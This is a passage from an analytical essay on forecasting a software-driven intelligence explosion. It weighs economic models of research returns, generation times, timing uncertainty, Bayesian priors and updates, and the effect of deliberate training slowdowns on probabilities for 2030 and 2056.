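In the column for 0.5, a workforce of any size can at most double the pace of research. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any automation.

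One estimate of σ uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which is high enough for an intelligence explosion.

But the companies' models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the leading model became more expensive even as each unit of compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 company-years of data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have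 to grow along with the models.

The data can't show which of the two methods is right. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could afford was constant, but the second method requires actual data on that number.

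Forethought gives several reasons to think small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that experiments need. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

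Whitfill and Wu's second method addresses the last point. Better algorithms also improve the leading models, so if experiments have to keep pace with those models, the number of experiments stays the same. A fixed advantage from working at small scale, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the condition for an explosion either. It raises the ceiling only once, and to keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

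Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress has a σ of 1, between the extremes, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under this formula, a software explosion on fixed compute requires r, the return when labour and compute grow together, to be above 1.8 rather than above 1, because r × 0.55 has to exceed 1. Most published central estimates of r are either between 1 and 1.8 or below 1.

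### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the basic model, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli illustrates the problem with this assumption using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the basic model were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

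Tadepalli's October 2026 model avoids this by splitting AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that each unit of compute does on those tasks. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency rises, research ends up waiting for the tasks that only humans can do, while a rise in capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work but forces the company to spread the same computers more thinly across them. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

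For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both are logarithmic rates, where 0.69 is one doubling. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributes to software, because his model holds compute fixed. The return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

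All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Of the six inputs, the growth rate of efficiency affects the outcome most. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

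Existing estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The falling price of running open models gives 1.17 a year, the falling compute needed to train language models gives 0.99, and image recognition gives 0.92. The fourth estimate, 0.09, comes from researchers who retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, and that only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. This fits Eth and Davidson's worry that researchers kept finding easy improvements because compute was growing. If 0.09 were right for a loop with fixed compute, r would be about 0.1, and each doubling would take nearly 400 times as long as the last.

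Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, so it doesn't cover the bottleneck on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. It also assumes that humans still do some tasks at every level of technology, which he notes makes it unsuitable for studying what happens after full automation.

### The time each cycle takes

In the basic model, every small improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train, test and start using each new system. In August 2026, Ord showed that the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would reach infinity.

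If a round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. Each multiplies AI's ability by a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains. For ability to become infinite by a given date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before it. Rounds that halve in length, such as 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, never add up to more than 12 months. Rounds of 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, where round n takes 6/n months, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows past any limit. Even a small fixed gain per round would therefore produce an asymptote if the rounds halved in length, while no finite gain per round would produce one if round n took 6/n months.

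Forethought suggests that AI could shorten its own training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make the next run a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks they are highly unlikely to approach zero. Some self-improvement loops, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions, are very fast, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements.

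Growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If a system's ability were squared every three months, it would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, and then to 100 million within nine months. Ord considers this kind of growth the default for a strong feedback loop, whereas the economists' equations had made it look like a rare special case. In his most plausible scenario, the growth rate rises as AI shortens generation times to machine speed, levels off at a very fast exponential, and then falls as AI approaches some ceiling.

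Ord has not shown that an explosion is impossible. Years of progress could still happen in months, because that requires only a period of high speed, not infinite speed. Ord adds that AI would be dangerous even if it made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, since a decade of progress would then take a year.

His result also implies that measurements alone cannot settle whether growth reaches an asymptote, because that depends on every later round, including those nobody has observed. A measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but r can fall as the easy improvements run out, and it must reach zero at the physical limit. Ord recommends tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report them.

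### Predicting the date

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled the forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and asked how well anyone could predict the date of a software explosion, even if they knew r exactly.

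In their model, ideas arrive at random. They come faster on average as AI improves, but any particular idea may be early or late. Randomness doesn't affect the threshold, so an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but it does affect the date. Li and colleagues take their figures from the September 2026 white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its central estimate of r is about 1.39, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. (That is faster than the basic formula implies, because the white paper's estimates also make a larger workforce more productive per researcher.)

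| Improvement from each idea | Average time until the model reaches infinity | Range that contains 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

The date is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small ideas, because short and long delays cancel out. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the same r could mean a wait of less than a year or of several years. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

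As the explosion approaches, the error in forecasting its timing shrinks only in proportion to the time left to act. With twofold ideas, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected remaining time, which is seven months when the explosion is expected in 19 months and about three weeks when it is expected in two months.

Recognising an explosion in progress would be hard for the same reason. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the original pace and the exact acceleration to look for. If each idea brought a 1% improvement, this observer would need to see 130 ideas to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. That would take just under seven months on average, leaving ten more months. If each idea brought a twofold improvement, nine would be enough, but they would take over 17 months to arrive, leaving less than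 two months. Real observers know much less and see progress only through model releases and benchmark scores.

Uncertainty about r makes the wait even harder to predict. The white paper cites a 90% range for r of 0.73 to 2.09. When r is above 1, the expected wait is roughly proportional to 1/(r − 1). It is 17 months for an r of 1.39, more than five years for 1.1 and more than fifty years for 1.01. Li and colleagues use the cited range as an illustration and find a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting over five years, and the average wait is infinite because values just above 1 produce such long delays. An r above 1 therefore does not guarantee an explosion by the end of 2030, even if full automation arrives tomorrow.

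Li and colleagues also confirm Ord's point about generation times, using a separate model with a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it. Any such delay, however short, prevents the asymptote. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the number of digits in AI's efficiency eventually doubles about every six months. For example, a hundredfold gain would become ten-thousandfold in that time, which most people would still call an explosion.

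### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks sustained explosive growth is unlikely, partly because its prior odds are low and partly because good ideas get harder to find. In his best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research gets harder in the same way, it might take ever more research effort to keep AI improving at the same rate.

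The chip data are poor evidence for that conclusion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, and Forethought reports similar figures for computing hardware. So progress in the field most often cited for its diminishing returns would have become explosive if better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers. But chipmakers were also spending more on factories and equipment throughout this period, and a software loop on fixed computers would not have that help.

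Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Thorstad argues that a process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest step, so speeding up the others achieves little. According to GovAI's white paper, though, preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. But Whitfill and Wu's second estimate describes the kind of bottleneck Thorstad has in mind, and no better data have yet ruled it out. Proponents can fairly reply that companies would move people and money to the slowest step, but moving researchers doesn't help if that step is a three-month training run.

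Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. Chess ratings, for example, rise by a roughly constant amount each time a program's speed doubles. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years also multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

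Thorstad can accept this and still challenge the case for an intelligence explosion, because the models in which r exceeds 1 mostly measure efficiency, so they predict more AI researchers but not necessarily smarter ones.

### What is measured and what is guessed

| Quantity | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|
| Growth in research staff | Measured from headcounts, though staff numbers are a rough guide to research effort |
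| Growth of time horizons | Measured, on tasks that a computer can score |
| Growth in efficiency | Estimated, with results from 0.09 to 1.17 a year |
| Whether labour can replace compute | Estimated from 27 company-years, with opposite answers from two methods |
| Generation time | Measurable inside companies, but not routinely published |
| r with compute fixed and AI doing all the research | Guessed by adjusting past values |
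| How far software is from its limits | Guessed |

The guesses matter most for estimating how far an explosion would go. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate one using the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to having more researchers work in parallel, the distance to the limits of software, and r. In a post summarising the paper, they estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the paper's formality would make such guesses look like evidence. The criticism is fair, although Davidson and Houlden call their own conclusions a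 guess.

Tadepalli writes that the 49% in his results "is not the probability of an SIE" (a software-driven intelligence explosion). It is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, and it depends on how he weighted the published estimates. Using only the estimate based on the price of running models would raise the central return on efficiency from 1.07 to 1.36 and produce explosions in more simulations, while using only the estimate of 0.09 would produce hardly any.

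The percentage also assumes that the model includes the right factors. In Tadepalli's simulations, the return on efficiency exceeds 1 in 56% of cases. If compute for experiments matters as much as it does in Greenblatt's formula, and if it grew as fast as staff in the past, the return would have to exceed 1.8 instead. A rough calculation from Tadepalli's published range suggests that only about 11% of cases would meet that threshold. But if AI researchers can learn all they need from small experiments, the 56% stands. This one disputed assumption changes the result by a factor of five, and running more simulations can't determine whether it is correct.

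An experiment might show how much a lack of compute would slow AI research. An AI company could freeze the computing budgets of some research teams for six months while giving them many more AI researchers, and let the budgets of similar teams grow as usual. If the teams with frozen budgets kept up, compute would look like a much less serious bottleneck. If they fell far behind, a software explosion would need a much higher r than most researchers have estimated.

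## From the evidence to a probability

Turning this evidence into a probability requires choosing a prior, judging how strongly each item favours an explosion, and combining the items without counting any of them twice. Each step involves guesswork. The inputs to the worked estimates are illustrative, and readers who disagree with an input can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Priors from seventy years of failure

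In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise is fixed but unknown, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

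Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the same rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as one failed attempt. After N failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

P = m / (N + m + 1)

With 64 failures by 2020, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With 70 failures by the end of 2026, it gives 5% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2056.

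Davidson doesn't trust these numbers. In 1956, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for any ambitious project. The answer also depends on how long one attempt lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

His alternative, a "semi-informative" prior, replaces the initial 50% with a probability based on how long comparable projects take. Among 11 major scientific and technological achievements, the median took 75 years. Mathematicians resolve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson considers these comparisons weak and settles on about 1 in 300 for AGI, with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as reasonable. If p₁ is this first-year probability, his preferred version of the formula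 is

P = m / (1/p₁ − 1 + N + m)

Setting p₁ to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows Davidson's 2021 calculations of the chance of AGI by 2036 for different values of p₁ and different start dates for serious attempts.

| Start date | p₁ = 1/50 | p₁ = 1/100 | p₁ = 1/300 | p₁ = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
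| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

One can argue for each start date. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650, and people have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability from 20% to 43%. With a p₁ of 1/300, the same move hardly matters, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. After 64 years of failure, their yearly probability has dropped only from 1/300 to 1/364.

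The bottom row is misleading because it gives a year in ancient Egypt the same chance of producing AGI as 2020. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the figure for a p₁ of 1/300 rose from 0.22% to 3.1%.

He also tried counting attempts by researchers' working years or by growth in compute. These methods gave higher central estimates, 8% and 15% respectively, because both quantities were growing fast. He arrived at about 8% by 2036 after combining the methods and allowing that AGI might be impossible. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

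Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how capable AI had become, so his 8% is a prior that people can update on that evidence. Updating on the growth in compute as well would count it twice, because the 8% is already partly based on it. A comparable prior for an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030 would be lower, because that window closes six years earlier and AGI might not lead to an explosion.

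### Five signs or one

Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2030, which is high by Davidson's standards, and then sees five signs, each twice as probable if the explosion is coming by then as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 32 and the credence rises to 78%. If all five reflect a single cause, they count as one sign and the credence rises only to 18%.

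Two signs are independent in the relevant sense if seeing one wouldn't change the probability of the other for someone who already knew whether an explosion was coming. Signs with a common cause aren't independent in this sense. Suppose reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is 80% likely to work very well if an explosion is coming, and 40% likely if it isn't. Suppose also that each sign, such as a high score on a mathematics test, appears 90% of the time if the method works very well and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

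| Signs seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 18% |

More signs of this kind can't push the ratio above 2, because they can at most establish that reinforcement learning works, and that fact has a ratio of 0.8/0.4. Multiplying the five ratios of 1.58 would instead give a combined ratio of about 10 and a credence of 53%.

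You can find common causes by listing what produced each sign, then asking whether the sign would still make an explosion more likely if you were already certain of that cause. For example, if you already knew that reinforcement learning worked well on checkable problems, one more solved mathematics problem would hardly change your estimate.

| Signs | Probable common cause |
|---|---|
| Longer time horizons, better scores on mathematics tests, solutions to open mathematical problems | Reinforcement learning works well on tasks with checkable answers |
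| The AI Futures Project's November forecast, Patel's change of mind, part of Christiano's forecast | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Growth in compute, purchases of chips, optimistic announcements by executives | Investors expect AI to become much more valuable |
| Useless evaluation designs, shorter time horizons on companies' own work | AI is weaker where nobody can score the answer automatically |

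The groups also overlap. METR's assessment relies on benchmarks, many with checkable answers, so it partly repeats the evidence in the top row. Sceptics also risk double-counting, since the two signs in the bottom row may be a single piece of evidence.

One AI model can also influence a forecast twice. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6 in the data on time horizons and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the model that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the forecast date for fully automated coding about six months earlier. The change is legitimate if he learned something from using the model that its measured horizon doesn't capture, but if he was impressed mainly by the horizon, he counted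 the same evidence twice.

### An estimate for 2030

An explosion by the end of 2030 requires both full automation and self-sustaining acceleration, so the table multiplies their probabilities. All the inputs are illustrative and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation arrives early enough | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Acceleration sustains itself, given automation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
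| Explosion by the end of 2030 | 3% | 20% | 56% |

Someone might choose the low inputs because AI still has poor research judgement and they expect a fixed supply of compute to hold back the loop. Someone else might choose the high inputs because they extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads and think small experiments will be enough. The high estimate is almost 19 times the low one, with a factor of 5.3 coming from disagreement about automation and a factor of 3.5 from disagreement about the loop.

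Full automation has to come early enough, because an explosion takes about 17 months in the central case that Li and colleagues modelled. Full automation in November 2030 would therefore be too late.

The two inputs may also be related. If AI automates research within three years, that is some evidence that the remaining improvements are easy to find, so a self-sustaining acceleration should be somewhat more likely than if automation came in 2045.

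Dividing automation into many steps can easily make the estimated probability too low. Suppose AI has to pass five milestones and each looks 80% likely today. Multiplying these probabilities gives 33%. But an AI that has passed the first four has probably overcome whatever made the fifth look doubtful. If the chance of passing each milestone given the earlier ones is really 95%, the chance of passing all five is 77%.

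### Present methods or new ideas

The same forecast can start from the dispute over missing ideas. Perhaps present methods, with more compute and ordinary refinements, are enough to automate AI research. Or perhaps researchers still need ideas as important as any they have found so far. Someone who is unsure should make a forecast for each case and average them, weighted by how likely each case is. With illustrative weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and illustrative probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 for an explosion by the end of 2030, the total is

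(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.32

About 94% of that total comes from the case in which present methods suffice. Most of the disagreement about 2030 therefore concerns the weight of 0.6 and the probability of 0.5. Doubling the 0.05 would raise the total by no more than two percentage points.

This 32% is higher than the 20% in the middle column above, and a careful forecaster can't hold both. To find the source of the difference, they can split each probability in the mixture into automation and acceleration. If present methods suffice, for example, the 0.5 might be a 0.8 chance of automation times a 0.625 chance of self-sustaining acceleration. If new ideas are needed, the 0.05 might be 0.1 times 0.5. The overall chance of automation is then 0.52, close to the middle column's 0.5, but the chance of acceleration after automation is about 0.62 instead of 0.4. The forecaster has to decide which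 chance of acceleration they believe.

The estimate for ASI by the end of 2056 has to include the slower routes as well as an intelligence explosion. These inputs are also illustrative.

| | Present methods suffice | New ideas needed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Explosion by the end of 2056 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 53% |
| ASI by then, if there is an explosion | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
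| ASI by then, if there is no explosion | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| ASI by the end of 2056 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 68% |

Slower routes contribute 20 of the 68 percentage points in the probability of ASI by 2056. This forecast also depends less than the 2030 forecast on whether present methods suffice. If the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are swapped, the probability of an explosion by 2030 falls from 32% to 23%, while the probability of ASI by 2056 falls only to 62%.

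### Why ignorance should widen a forecast

Nobody has an accepted theory of general intelligence, and people who don't understand what an explosion requires can't be confident that it is near or that it is far away. They should spread their credence over a wider range of dates, which may raise or lower their probability for 2030 depending on where they started. The lack of a theory is therefore not a reason to give every forecast of an explosion a low probability.

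The table uses a log-normal distribution, in which a wait shorter than half the median is as likely as one longer than twice the median. Each wait starts at the end of 2026, and the calculation assumes that an explosion eventually happens.

| Median wait | Range that contains 80% of the credence | Explosion by end of 2030 | Explosion by end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 11–38 years | 0.06% | 79% |
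| 20 years | 6–72 years | 5% | 66% |
| 20 years | 3–137 years | 14% | 61% |
| 2 years | 1–4 years | 92% | Over 99% |
| 2 years | 3.5 months–14 years | 68% | 96% |

A sceptic whose median estimate is 20 years away, but who admits to being less certain of the timing, should therefore raise their probability for 2030 from almost nothing to 14% in the widest case. The same admission should lower the probability of someone who expects an explosion within two years. But doubt about whether an explosion is possible at all lowers every figure. If the sceptic thinks it has a 20% chance of never happening, the 14% becomes 11%.

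In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument for it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence the argument rests on. (This is different from Good's "weight of evidence".) Suppose you have tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and you have a second coin that you have never tossed. Laplace's rule gives both a 50% chance of heads. If you then toss each coin ten times and get nine heads with each, the probability rises to 50.4% for the first coin and 83% for the second.

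Forecasts of an explosion are more like the new coin. Lifland and colleagues reported more confidence in August because they had better evidence, which gave their forecast more weight in Keynes's sense. But METR's assessment soon moved that forecast a long way, so even the improved evidence can't have had much weight.

### Ranges of credence

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence a forecaster has. One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Its standard example is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

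Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared in size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Good took the milder view that most personal probabilities can only be given as intervals, though he often found it convenient to use precise numbers.

The low, middle and high estimates for 2030, which are 3%, 20% and 56%, could form such a committee. New evidence updates each estimate separately by Bayes' rule. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise them to 6%, 33% and 72%. Reporting all three, rather than their average, shows how much they disagree.

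The most serious objection is that a committee can become unable to learn. Someone who wants to assume nothing might include every credence strictly between 0 and 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would move a member from 10% to 99%, but it would move a member at one in a billion only to about one in a million. Some members always start lower still, so the committee's range is the same after the evidence as before. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* credits this objection to the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder.

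The obvious remedy is to leave out the most extreme members, but choosing the cut-off can be as arbitrary as choosing a single prior. The philosopher Seamus Bradley accepts that precise probabilities do a reasonable job but argues that some imprecise ones do better, and he includes learning from evidence among his criteria. For an intelligence explosion, a range of 0 to 100% is useless because no observation could narrow it, but a small committee whose members can each defend their inputs avoids the worst of this problem.

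### What a quiet year would show

The probability that an intelligence explosion starts by a fixed date should fall as time passes without one, even if nobody learns anything else. If an explosion has a constant 10% chance of starting in any year, the chance over four years is 34%. After one year without an explosion, three years remain and the chance is 27%.

Years that pass without AI are also evidence, and they should change a forecast most when the forecaster was confident about the timing. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online discussion from 2011, gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that AI is possible and expects it with equal probability in any year from 2000 to 2100. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, their credence that it is possible should still be about 82%. If they had instead expected it around 2050, with a standard deviation of ten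 years, and it still hadn't arrived by 2070, their credence should drop to 17%.

Suppose that 2027 turns out to be quiet. To prevent later arguments, forecasters should define this now, for instance as a year in which Anthropic's pace of progress stays near twice the old rate and AI's research judgement doesn't noticeably improve. If present methods suffice, a quiet year might have a 50% chance. If new ideas are needed, it might have a 90% chance. Bayes' rule changes both the weights and the forecasts for each case. (These inputs, again, are illustrative.)

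| | Present methods suffice | New ideas needed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight now | 60% | 40% | |
| Weight after a quiet year | 45% | 55% | |
| Weight after an eventful year | 88% | 12% | |
| Explosion by end of 2030, now | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| Explosion by end of 2030, after a quiet year | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| Explosion by end of 2030, after an eventful year | 70% | 20% | 64% |

The figures for each case are based on the assumption that most intelligence explosions before 2031 would give some warning in 2027. If 2027 passed without any warning, the credence for 2030 would therefore fall by more than half. Changing only the weights in the long forecast would lower the probability of ASI by 2056 from 68% to 64%.

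The current 32% equals the average of the two possible future credences, weighted by the 66% chance of a quiet year and the 34% chance of an eventful one. Any consistent forecast must have this property. Someone who says 32% today but fully expects to say 50% next year should already say 50%.

A year's evidence is usually mixed. In August 2025, Greenblatt found that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but he saw none of the very large jumps that much heavier use of reinforcement learning might have produced. This is evidence against the fastest scenarios, but it doesn't suggest that progress has stalled.

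Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast in November by discarding simulated futures that didn't match METR's findings. In the futures where AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by that month, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A speed-up as large as 1.7 times was very unlikely under the original model, so the remaining futures may share unusual assumptions. That is a reason to trust their dates less than those from a model in which the result was likely.

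### Forecasts and deliberate slowdowns

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

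The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't stop its research. Amodei's description can also be right, since a company may lose its lead in six weeks without the date of an explosion changing much.

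Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

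These delays hardly affect a forecast for 2030. If the illustrative 32% is spread evenly over four years, each year contributes eight percentage points. A delay of 126 days would reduce the total to about 29%, and a delay of three days would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point. An effective international agreement could reduce it far more. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments achieved this, they would nearly rule out an explosion by 2030, but superintelligence could still arrive well before 2056.

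A forecast that takes policy into account has to average over these possibilities.

| Policy | Illustrative probability of the policy | Explosion by end of 2030 under it |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate slowdown | 50% | 32% |
| 60-day waiting periods | 35% | 29% |
| International agreement to delay | 15% | 2% |
| Weighted total | | 26% |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend on what people choose to do, and aren't a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The timing of an intelligence explosion depends on those choices too. A frightening forecast may even prevent the event it predicts, if governments act on it. Forecasters who want to be graded fairly should therefore state what policy they assume.

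The assumption also affects how much a quiet year should change the weights. If companies stop training new models, a quiet 2027 is almost certain whether or not present methods suffice, so the weights should stay at 60% and 40%.

### When the exact number matters

In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent if an explosion came. Suppose inspectors inside AI companies would cost a government 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm in an explosion. The government should hire them if the probability is above 2%. The low, middle and high estimates of 3%, 20% and 56% are all above that threshold, so the government can make this decision without settling which estimate is right.

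A long pause in training new models might do 30 units of harm and prevent 100, which puts the threshold for supporting it at 30%. Someone at 20% should oppose the pause, and someone at 56% should support it. Someone at 32% is so close to the threshold that a small change in any input could reverse their decision, so better measurements of the loop could be very valuable to them.

Waiting a year would make the choice clear, since the illustrative credence would then be either 15% or 64%, but it is dangerous if an explosion could begin during that year or if a pause would take a year to negotiate. As Bradley points out, engineers have to design flood defences before anyone knows how future floods will be distributed. A government could start now to negotiate a pause and build the means to verify it, at much lower cost than pausing, and decide at the end of 2027 whether to pause.
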